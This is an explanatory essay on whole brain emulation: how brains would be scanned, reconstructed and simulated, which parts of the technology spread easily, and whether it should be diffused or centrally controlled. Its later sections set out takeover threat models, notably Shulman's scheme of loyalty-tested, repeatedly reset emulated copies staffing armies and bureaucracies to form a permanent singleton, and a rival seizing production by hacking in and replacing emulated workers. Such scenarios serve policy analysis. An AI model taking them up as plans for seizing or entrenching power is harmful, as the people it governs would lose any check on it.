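# Should brain emulation technology be spread widely or centrally controlled?

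## What is brain emulation, and what is the dispute about?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic idea: scan one brain in detail, then use the scan to build a software model, called an emulation, that is faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has yet made an emulation of a human being. Because anyone who holds a piece of software can copy it, people disagree about who should hold emulation technology. Some want it spread widely, so that no single party can use it to take power. Others want it tightly controlled, because they expect wide access to bring theft, uncontrolled copying and a collapse in pay.

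Emulation requires more than imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none, because it would reproduce the causal processes inside the brain as well as the person's words.

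### From a brain to a program

Technicians first preserve the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place and end all activity in it. Every method that now maps whole brains in enough detail works on dead tissue and destroys it.

The next step is to scan the brain. Machines cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Alternatively, technicians swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can pick out the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The brain's thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop mostly thought that emulation would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

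Reconstruction turns the images into a data file that records one brain's structure (a scan, for short). Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. The main part of the scan is a complete wiring diagram, or connectome.

Nobody yet knows how to finish the modelling step. A connectome records which neurons connect, but little about how each one will respond to a signal. Researchers must supply equations for every type of neuron and synapse and fit the numbers in them, partly from recordings of living animals. The equations must also cover learning. Most demonstrations so far leave it out by freezing the connections, according to the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, and a frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. An emulated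 lawyer who forgot each meeting as it ended would be worth little to an owner, so learning matters to the dispute as much as scan quality does.

Running the model takes compute (computer hardware and time on it) and at least a crude simulated body and surroundings. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early account of how emulation would change society, Hanson (1994) expected that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

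Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be a level of detail, somewhere between the single atom and the whole brain, at which a simplified description captures whatever effect the finer workings have on behaviour. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can reproduce an old machine by modelling its ones and zeros and ignoring the exact currents in its wires. There is no such level in a turbulent fluid, where a forecaster who leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. If brains also lack one, emulation is infeasible. Most of the 2007 participants placed the level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

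Neuroscientists in general are less sure. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, about one in thirteen of those invited. Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory lies mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than in molecular detail. But the median respondent gave only about a 40 percent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough, even in theory, to build an emulation. The median forecast for the first human emulation was around 2125.

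The failure to emulate *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long, is a serious reason to doubt that brain emulation is feasible. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation of the animal. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. Part of the reason may be that neurons also influence one another without synapses. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a talk in which Barry Bentley of the Bioengineering Research Group reported that synapses connect only about 1 percent of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. The failures with the worm do not refute emulation, but they do mean that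 an emulator needs more than wiring, and nobody yet knows how much more. Deng plans to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

### Copying, speed and saving

If brain emulation works, its most consequential property would be exact copying. A computer could copy an emulation's state to other hardware while the original kept running. The two minds would start with the same memories and skills, then diverge. In Hanson's example, a copy of an emulated contract lawyer could start work at once, without the upbringing and training a human lawyer needs. A saved emulation from which someone makes working copies is a template, and all the copies that descend from it form a lineage. A single owner with one good template and enough compute could staff much of a profession.

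Anyone who can pay for the hardware can also adjust an emulation's speed. In one of Hanson's illustrations, an emulation runs about 260 times faster than a biological brain and would live through a year in about 34 hours. A company or government with emulations this fast could do a rival's year of planning in that time. The advantage shrinks when the work has to wait for slower people or physical processes, and Hanson expected early emulations to face that limit.

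Emulations could also be saved and restored. An owner who kept a backup could restart an emulation after an accident, and it would lose only its experience since the last save. Whoever held the backup could also run the emulation repeatedly from the same saved moment and vary the treatment each time. Hanson thought that if someone could reshape an emulation's values this way, with the software equivalent of drugs or even with torture, someone probably would.

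Emulations could shift wealth and power even if they felt nothing, as long as they behaved like skilled people. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that achieving this behavior requires no strong philosophical assumption. But whether anyone can wrong an emulation by stealing it or hurting it depends, at least in large part, on whether it has experiences.

### Wide access or central control

Opinions on who should hold the technology range from diffusion to central control. Under diffusion, many independent parties can scan brains, obtain the software and run emulations. Under central control, one party, or a small group acting together, decides who may scan brains and who may copy or run emulations.

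The case for diffusion starts from the danger of capture, in which one party gains control of the technology and uses it for its own power. Whoever develops emulation first would have an advantage in doing this. Hanson pictured billions of copies of the first few dozen emulated people filling almost every kind of job. A company or government that owned those templates would command most of the labour in an economy, and would no longer need the cooperation of the people who supply that labour now. *Whole brain emulation*, a short assessment by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses on global problems, adds that emulated people would neither die nor physically age. Their existence could therefore fix one set of values in place for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian regime. Wide access is meant to protect against capture, because no party could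 outgrow its rivals by copying emulated people if the rivals could do the same.

Advocates of central control can argue that a stolen copy is hard to get back. Hanson wrote that a person who lost even one to pirates might end up with "millions of illicit copies tortured into working as slaves". Even without theft, a few emulations willing to copy themselves without limit could drag down wages in a whole trade, including for biological workers. Both are dangers of proliferation, the spread of the technology to parties who misuse it or whom no rule can bind. Each new holder gives thieves another system to break into and may ignore the limits others have agreed on, which is a reason to keep the number of holders small.

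A person can fear both theft and abuse of the technology, and Hanson's article gives reasons for each. The obvious remedy for one makes the other more likely, though. Limiting the technology to fewer holders leaves fewer places to steal it from, but also fewer rivals able to check an abuse.

The argument has developed over about thirty years, and it was not always framed as a choice between spreading the technology and controlling it. In 1994 Hanson, writing mainly about economics, wanted emulation to go ahead, with taxes to compensate the losers if necessary, because he thought delay would only enlarge the advantage of the earliest emulations. The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom treated emulation as an engineering programme with milestones, and the workshop behind it deliberately left out social consequences. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) addressed openness directly and argued that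 the answer depends on whether operators can secure the computers that run emulations.

Interest revived in 2023 because many researchers had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than before. AGI is AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. In May, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, brought thirty researchers together for two days to ask whether emulation could arrive in time to help. The hope was that software built directly on human brains would share human values and lower the risk from AI that does not. The participants were to review the technology, outline paths to a full emulation, judge how far a concerted effort could speed things up, and identify the ethical and strategic risks. The organisers made the plan conditional on AGI not coming too soon, on effort being able to accelerate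 emulation, and on the acceleration not creating new dangers.

Salamon had already proposed emulation as a stage on the way to safe AI, though not as a stable resting point, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Human motives may not make emulations safe, since people can be selfish and cruel, as 80,000 Hours notes. The question of openness also came up again at the 2023 meeting, where Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, stressed that people working on emulation should consider keeping technical insights confidential, whereas Eckersley and Sandberg had tentatively favoured open science and open-source code.

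### Will emulation come before human-level AI?

Hanson's scenario explicitly assumes that emulation arrives before anyone can write human-level AI from scratch. Experts now think that order is unlikely. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 academics, including philosophers and cognitive scientists, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly a human's capacity to fare well or badly, so both a conscious emulation and a conscious chatbot would qualify.

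The median respondent gave a 27.5 percent chance that the first digital mind would precede AGI. Respondents rated brain simulations the most likely to be capable of having experiences in principle, with a median of 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine-learning systems. But they thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system than a brain simulation. The median estimates were 50 percent for a machine-learning system, 15 percent for a brain simulation, 10 percent for some other design, and 20 percent for there never being a digital mind.

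Caviola and Saad did not ask directly whether an emulation would come before AGI, but the answers suggest that respondents thought it unlikely. Emulations are only one of the kinds of digital mind that could make up the 27.5 percent. In written comments, respondents cited slow progress in brain scanning and large simulation projects that had missed their goals. At least one thought that emulation could come first only if developers of machine-learning AGI observed a coordinated moratorium. The sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, which could well inflate the figures for digital minds in general. The effect on the share for emulations is harder to guess.

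Other assessments also expect AGI to arrive before human brain emulation. Saad (2025) calls progress toward detailed human brain emulation modest compared with progress in deep learning, and thinks emulation may take decades, if it happens at all. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would follow AGI by at least about a year, because laboratories would still have to chemically treat and image real tissue, and test the method on mice before risking a human brain.

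The dispute over ownership therefore depends on someone finding a level of detail at which emulation works while copies of human minds are still worth having. If machine-learning systems could already do nearly all paid work, owning a template would give a party far less power, and emulated workers would compete with those systems as well as with one another. Emulated people would still be in danger, since someone could steal and mistreat a copy whatever its labour was worth.

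## Which parts of the technology spread easily, and which stay scarce?

Scanning brains, obtaining the software and running emulations are separate abilities. They depend on five layers of technology that differ greatly in how much they cost to acquire and duplicate. Someone with a template and enough compute but no scanner could run copies of people others had scanned, but could not scan anyone new. Without compute, they could not run the template at all. Some layers could therefore be widespread while others are closely held, whatever policy anyone intended.

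The table gives rough figures for a human brain, or for a mouse where there is no usable human estimate. The human figures are extrapolations, because nobody has scanned a whole human brain in enough detail.

| Layer | First unit | One more | Who has it in 2026 | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning machines | $15–300 billion for 30,000 electron microscopes | Little new equipment, but fresh tissue work for every brain | A handful of facilities | Yes, because the plant is large and hard to hide |
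| Image reconstruction | $1 billion to $21 billion for a mouse, if people check the tracing | Much less, if software does the checking | Google and a few research institutes | Not the software |
| Emulation software | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars, data included | Almost nothing | Nobody, for humans; fly models are public | No |
| Scan files and templates | About $100 billion for the first human scan | Storage for 1–3 petabytes (million gigabytes) | Nobody, for humans; fly scans are public | No |
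| Compute | About 20,000 graphics processors for one emulation | The same again | Large AI companies and government laboratories | Yes, by cutting off power or access |

### Scanning machines

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one such machine, allowing for downtime and changes of sample, records 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels, here cubes 10 nanometres across) a second. At the higher speed, twenty machines would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years in total. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is about 2,400 times larger and would take about 190,000 microscope-years. A 2023 study that Zanichelli and colleagues cite implies 300,000 microscope-years, or 30,000 microscopes running for a decade.

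One advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million to set up, and about as much again to maintain over three to five years. Setting up 30,000 of them would cost $15 billion to $300 billion before maintenance. Only a few facilities in the world own several of the fast machines.

Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel, could make each brain-scanning machine cheap. In 2025 a team led by Tavakoli used it to trace neurons in mouse tissue with a standard light microscope of a kind many biology laboratories own. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, a pace at which a human brain would need close to 900,000 microscope-years. But Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the microscope rather than the tissue preparation, and they think faster optics could catch up with electron microscopes. If so, nobody could control scanning by watching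 sales of a few specialised instruments. Anyone scanning a human brain would still need thousands of microscopes in one place, along with staff to cut, swell and stain more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue.

The scale of the work tends to concentrate the technology in a few organisations, even if nobody tries to restrict it. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues already expect the work to move from scattered university laboratories to a central facility, which they note might reduce the number of groups able to contribute. For a human brain, they imagine plants the size of a modern semiconductor factory.

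A second human brain scan would cost less than the first because the microscopes would already be paid for, but it would still be expensive. Schons (2026), in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, roughly estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each, if software takes over the checking of traced neurons. The estimate simply multiplies mouse costs by a thousand, so it could be badly wrong. If it is roughly right, only rich governments and the largest companies would be able to scan new people, even long after the method became public.

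### Image reconstruction

Reconstruction has become much cheaper. The 1986 wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, counting everything from preparing the tissue to checking the result. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron.

That is still far too much for a large brain. The short summary of the same project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human as the thresholds for a whole wiring diagram. Dividing by the number of neurons gives the price each budget allows:

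- Mouse: $1 billion ÷ 70 million neurons ≈ $14 per neuron.
- Human: $100 billion ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ $1.16 per neuron.

At $100 per neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The project's summary forecasts a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human brain just within the $100 billion budget. Schons also gives a much harder target of one cent per neuron, which assumes a budget of $1 billion.

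The price for fish may be a poor guide to mammals, because mammals' neurons are larger and branch more. According to Schons, a person can proofread a fruit fly neuron in 20 to 30 minutes but may need 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. This is why proofreading made up most of the cost in a 2023 estimate for the mouse by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the whole job could take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the same study, say only that proofreading could cost upwards of $1 billion, so the total is very uncertain, though proofreading would cost more than imaging on either figure.

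Software is now taking over that work. In 2025 Google researchers described PATHFINDER, which proposes ways to join fragments of a neuron and uses a second model to check whether the result is shaped like a real neuron. They reported an 84-fold increase in how much tissue a proofreader could get through, on high-quality images from one type of microscope. Given this and advances in expansion microscopy and in labelling neurons with proteins, Schons now sees a path to a full mouse brain map in about five years for $100 million.

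If tools like this work on human tissue, reconstruction will become much easier to spread, because a tracing program can be copied in minutes, while a large team of trained proofreaders is expensive to assemble and hard to hide. Early leaders would still keep an advantage for a while. Every neuron that a person corrects is training data for the next program, so whoever has paid for the most proofreading can build the best tools. Publishing wiring diagrams gives away part of that advantage.

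### Emulation software

Anyone can already download several programs for simulating networks of neurons. But there aren't enough recordings from living brains to fit the simulations to. No experiment has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while picking out each cell's individual signals. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons, for minutes at a time.

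Good data are expensive and less widely shared than the open fly maps might suggest. A project that recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanned the same animal has cost more than $10 million since 2019, according to Schons. Experts who spoke to Zanichelli and colleagues guessed that less than 5 percent of existing recordings of neural activity are public in any form.

Skilled people are scarce too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Much of what they know comes from years of lab work and has not been published. A single rich employer could hire a large share of them, which would concentrate the technology even if no law or secrecy restricted it.

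Schons estimates that the first convincing emulation of an insect or larval fish would cost around $100 million, a mouse $1 billion in the 2030s, and a human tens of billions by the late 2040s. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. The finished software would cost almost nothing to copy. Much of it would also work for more than one person, since a good model of how one type of neuron fires should apply, with adjustments, to that type in any brain.

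The first human models may be generic. Schons expects developers to pool data from many brains into a model without any individual's memories or personality. Such a model would not strictly be an emulation, but if it behaved like a capable adult, its owner could still put many copies to work, so most of the arguments about power and pay would also apply to it.

### Scan files and templates

The raw images of a human brain would be almost impossible to share. At 10-nanometre resolution, they would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage available in the world in 2025. The best compression they describe shrinks such images 128-fold, which would still leave 16 to 22 billion gigabytes, an amount few organisations could store.

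A template would be far smaller than the raw images. Schons estimates that a running human-scale model with simple neurons would occupy 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and a saved copy should be about the same size, roughly a million times smaller than the images. It would fit on 33 to 100 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, or could be sent over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about nine days to four weeks. A more detailed model would need more room.

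The gap in cost between the first unit and the next is larger for brain scans than for any other layer of the technology. The first scan might cost $100 billion, while a second copy of the file would cost about as much as a rack of drives. A court could order all holders of a scan to delete it, but could never be sure that it had found them all.

Copying a template file does not help anyone scan a new brain. Suppose three organisations could scan people and a thousand others held templates. The thousand could all run emulations, but the three would decide whose minds were emulated, and the thousand's workforce would consist of a few people copied many times. Spreading templates this way would protect against a monopoly on labour, but not against the scanning organisations choosing people loyal to them.

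### Compute

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating one human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. The range is so wide because no one knows how much biological detail an emulation must include. More recent estimates are narrower mainly because they assume a particular level of detail. Schons, for example, assumes the simplest kind of model neuron and calculates that a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI) and a human brain about 20,000.

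Several organisations already have that much hardware. One cluster that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, built by the AI company xAI, started with 100,000 GPUs, enough by this count for five emulations. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, running one emulation at human speed would cost $40,000 an hour, and each additional copy would cost the same. A party that stole a template but had no access to a cluster could store it, at considerable expense, but could not run it at human speed.

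The largest attempt so far suggests that 20,000 GPUs may be too few. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs that ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain. Much of the delay came from communication between processors. The team had no human wiring diagram and inferred the connections from brain imaging too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation tested the hardware but did not emulate a particular person's brain.

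That bottleneck affects how quickly compute could spread. Peak chip speed has roughly tripled every two years, but the speed at which chips read their memory has grown only 1.6-fold in the same time. At these rates, one chip could match 20,000 of today's chips in about 18 years if chip speed were the only limit, or in about 42 years if memory were the limit. Better software could shorten both periods. Zanichelli and colleagues think that updating connections only when a signal arrives, rather than thousands of times a second, could cut the calculations by a few orders of magnitude, although the gain shrinks in dense and busy networks.

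Compute is also one of the easier layers to take away. A cloud company can close an account, and a government can cut the power to a data centre. Neither would work if an emulation could run on a home computer.

### The fruit fly, released to everyone

The fruit fly is the only case in which several of these layers have spread. In 2024 a large group of laboratories published FlyWire, the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Correcting the diagram's first version took 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault. Anyone could download the result.

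Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working simulation that same year. They used one of the simplest models of a neuron, which adds up incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. As Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains, every neuron had the same settings. The strength of each connection came straight from the wiring diagram:

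strength from neuron *j* to neuron *i* = *w* × *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, made negative if they are inhibitory, and *w* is a single number for the whole brain, which the team found by trial and error. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding. The model got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose report Shiu co-wrote.

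Meanwhile, other groups had built virtual fly bodies, mostly with simple controllers instead of a brain. In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in which Shiu holds equity, presented a simulated fly with a body.

A bigger release came on 3 September 2026, when the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, the University of Cambridge and Google published a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so a simulation can follow signals from the senses through the brain and towards the muscles. The project took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Two days after the release, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly moving through the video game Minecraft under the control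 of a simulation built on the map. Smith's only help came from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model.

Within weeks, other programmers had connected versions of the map to the shooting game Doom, a robot, trading software and web browsers, all of which the licence allowed. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes one Minecraft add-on that packs the wiring into a file. Its code drops any connection with fewer than five synapses, which leaves about 6.3 million connections, and compresses the rest to roughly 23 megabytes. The file comes with the add-on, so every player would still have the map if Janelia took down its servers.

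Most of these flies do much less than the videos suggest. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most do not run a full loop from sensation through the brain to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, was trained on one song, makes little use of what it sees and fails on other songs. Some projects put a flexible learning program on top of the wiring or retrain the connections, so the fly's own wiring hardly matters. The speed of reuse is therefore partly an illusion, because the data spread in two days but nobody has a working fly emulation.

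Even the more careful models leave out a lot. Shiu's simulation cannot learn, and most of its neurons stay silent unless the experimenter stimulates something. When Zanichelli and colleagues finished their report in September 2025, nobody had simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active even at their normal resting level. Modelers partly guess the strength and timing of each synapse, and they mostly ignore the chemicals that shift a brain between states such as hunger and sleep. The models' activity matches that of real flies in a few circuits, but there is little data for checking the rest of the brain.

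The fly is good evidence about how scan files spread. It suggests that a public wiring diagram will reach people with no laboratory almost at once, that AI tools make it easier for them to use, and that nobody can recall it. It is much weaker evidence about the other layers of the technology, because a fly's brain is small enough to run on a gaming computer. At the Minecraft file's rate of about 7.4 bytes per connection before compression, the 164 trillion synapses in the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, would take up about 1.2 petabytes.

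The fly case is also weak evidence of what the owners of a human template would do. The fly's mappers wanted other scientists to use their work, and lost nothing when strangers put it in a game. An organisation that had spent $100 billion on the first human template could copy it to create a workforce, so it would have a strong reason not to share it.

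## How could one party use emulation to take power?

An organisation that kept the first human template to itself would own a workforce but would not yet rule anyone. It could gain power by outgrowing its rivals, by using emulations to replace soldiers and officials who might disobey it, or, in a democracy, by creating emulations to vote for it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Suppose two economies are the same size, and each could double its output every *d* weeks once it had emulations to do the work. One of them gets emulations *L* weeks before the other. If the follower hardly grows while it waits, then by the time it starts, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's will be

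ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

If the leader doubles in size every 4 weeks and has a 26-week lead, it doubles six and a half times and ends up about 90 times larger. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent a year, the same lead would put it about 1.5 percent ahead.

| Output doubles every | Ratio after a 4-week lead | Ratio after a 26-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 16 to 1 | 67 million to 1 |
| 4 weeks | 2 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
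| 13 weeks | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.05 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 23 years (3 percent a year) | 1.002 to 1 | 1.015 to 1 |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and the evidence for four weeks is thin. The figure goes back to Hanson, who in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* compared the arrival of human-level machine intelligence to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson reasons that another such transition would speed up growth 60- to 250-fold, so that a world economy that now doubles in about 15 years would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three to thirteen weeks. At thirteen weeks, a half-year lead gives an advantage of 4 to 1 rather than 90 to 1. Hanson kept the faster figure in Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), predicting doublings every month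 or faster.

Two past transitions are not much to extrapolate from. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks could limit production. Emulated workers would face the same bottlenecks. Unless chips or software improved, a workforce 90 times larger would need 90 times as much compute, plus the power stations and buildings to run it. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that physical production will speed up later and more slowly than AI software, because robots take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI. A mature emulation economy might double every four weeks, but growth would probably be slower in the first months after someone builds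 a template.

The formula also assumes that the two economies start at the same size. A company with a thousandth of the world's output would need about ten doublings, or 40 weeks, to match everyone else combined, even if everyone else did not grow. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need a little over six weeks.

Once the follower starts growing at the same steady rate, the ratio stops changing. The leader would pull further ahead only if growth itself kept accelerating, a possibility that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines. Its reasoning is that an economy able to turn output into new workers will grow faster as it gets larger. One simple model of this is

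*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Take two countries, one twice the size of the other. When the larger has doubled its output, it will be three times the size of the smaller, and when it has grown tenfold, it will be eleven times the size.

Real countries also trade with and copy one another, which shrinks a leader's advantage. Forethought argues that a country with 25 percent of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded among themselves. It would first need more than half of world output. Copying is a bigger obstacle, because followers can steal or imitate what the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies compete to sell new technology abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated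 effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had already seized the government might make that effort.

With emulation, the lead lasts until a rival has both a template and the compute to run it. Advocates of diffusion therefore have a good argument for spreading templates and hardware early. With a doubling every four weeks, cutting the lead from 26 weeks to 4 reduces the leader's advantage from 90-fold to 2-fold.

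A party that led in output would also lead in thinking time. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that emulations would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double. At that speed, if the economy doubled every four weeks, a 26-week lead would give the leader's emulations at least 650 years of experience before the follower's began work.

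The leader gains control over others only when it uses its wealth to coerce them. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that rivals may be more likely to race for overwhelming military dominance than to attack at once, because the winner could easily coerce the others. They also see a new motive for conquest. An army that massacres a human population destroys the economy it wanted, but an attacker who hacks into a country's computers and replaces its emulated workers can keep the hardware and take over production.

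### Replacing the people who might disobey

Even a rich ruler needs people to carry out orders. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how a ruler could fill those jobs with copies of people already known to be loyal. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

The party would first choose whom to copy. The best candidates would be productive people who would accept deletion because of their values or their beliefs about survival. Shulman thought such people already exist. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who believes the person survives might see being deleted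 and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier may accept death for a country.

Examiners can then put copies of the candidate through psychological tests and staged situations, including chances to betray the owner, while watching the emulation software directly. They can repeat these tests many times. If the results are good, the owner makes working copies from a state saved before the tests, so the working copies don't remember them. A dictator today can't erase a bodyguard's memory of being tested.

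The last step is to keep the working copies from changing. Experience could alter their values, so after a short period of work the owner deletes each copy and starts a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman thought a ruler could copy such states billions of times to staff a uniform army, police force and bureaucracy, perhaps with one watcher for every other resident. A government with that staff could enforce a liberal constitution or make a totalitarian regime permanent. The same methods might produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent threats to its rule. Shulman thought rival lineages could also form a singleton by agreement, using joint inspection teams.

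The first regimes to use emulations would have too little computing power to run many of them. If each emulation needed 20,000 GPUs, the estimate for simple model neurons, a country of 10 million people would need 200 billion GPUs to have a separate emulation watch each resident. An early regime would therefore have to use emulations where a person's refusal to obey would hurt it most, such as commanding weapons or investigating other officials, and leave ordinary policing to people or machines.

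Loyalty of this kind could also weaken deterrence. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own survival would have strong reason to oppose a first strike, since each would face a 90 percent chance of death. Members of a superorganism would see the losses as ordinary deletion, because the survivors could use the spoils to build new hardware and make new copies. A population cut to a tenth needs about 3.3 doublings to recover, or about 13 weeks if it doubles every four weeks.

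The attacker could recover that quickly only if its chip factories survived the retaliation or it captured the enemy's factories. The example also assumes that whoever orders the strike is as replaceable as the troops. A biological dictator with an emulated army would still face a 90 percent chance of dying, so deterrence might hold until the leadership was emulated too.

Shulman also argued that competition would favour superorganisms even if no ruler set out to build one. An owner could save a worker at its most alert, run a copy for one short task, delete it and start again, which might multiply output severalfold. Workers who wanted to go on living would resist. A country that banned the practice could fall behind a rival that allowed it, and then either drop the ban or come under the rival's influence.

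### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. He cites evidence from evolution and human institutions. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a team agrees more than a nation. He argues that if sharing values were easy and hugely useful, large groups that did it should already have won.

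Hanson suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that an owner could install everywhere with almost no effort. But values may be bound up with everything else a mind has learned, so that parts of a large organisation that adapt to different conditions will also come to want different things. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of effort. Agreement would not guarantee coordination either, since people who want the same thing can still get in each other's way. Hanson says that even if more agreement helped, it would justify groups somewhat larger than today's, but not one that includes the whole world.

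An owner who keeps resetting workers to a single version loses most of what they learn. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that learning into one mind. The version that does best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist would be. Hanson expects such a workforce to innovate far less.

Hanson also thinks an owner who makes emulations more loyal will probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. His reason is that genetic and cultural evolution have been fitting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time.

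The reply then argues that owners may not need devotion at all, because property, contracts and trade already get people to accept hard outcomes. Farmers who could not grow enough food on their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have displaced others, though they did not share a single will. Emulations could go further and agree to the terms of a copy's life before making it, including that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its upkeep. They would need some willingness to accept such deals, but much less than they would need to sacrifice themselves for a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them, and applying those rights within a lineage would add little cost.

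Hanson concedes that if training is expensive, all the workers in some range of tasks may be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies will find it a little easier to agree with one another. But he sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on a larger scale.

The reply seriously weakens Shulman's evolutionary argument. If resetting workers slows innovation and contracts secure most of the gains, a superorganism has no clear advantage in the market, and competition need not produce a world of superorganisms. The reply also makes Shulman's route to a singleton look much less likely, because it depends on lasting agreement across enormous and varied organisations.

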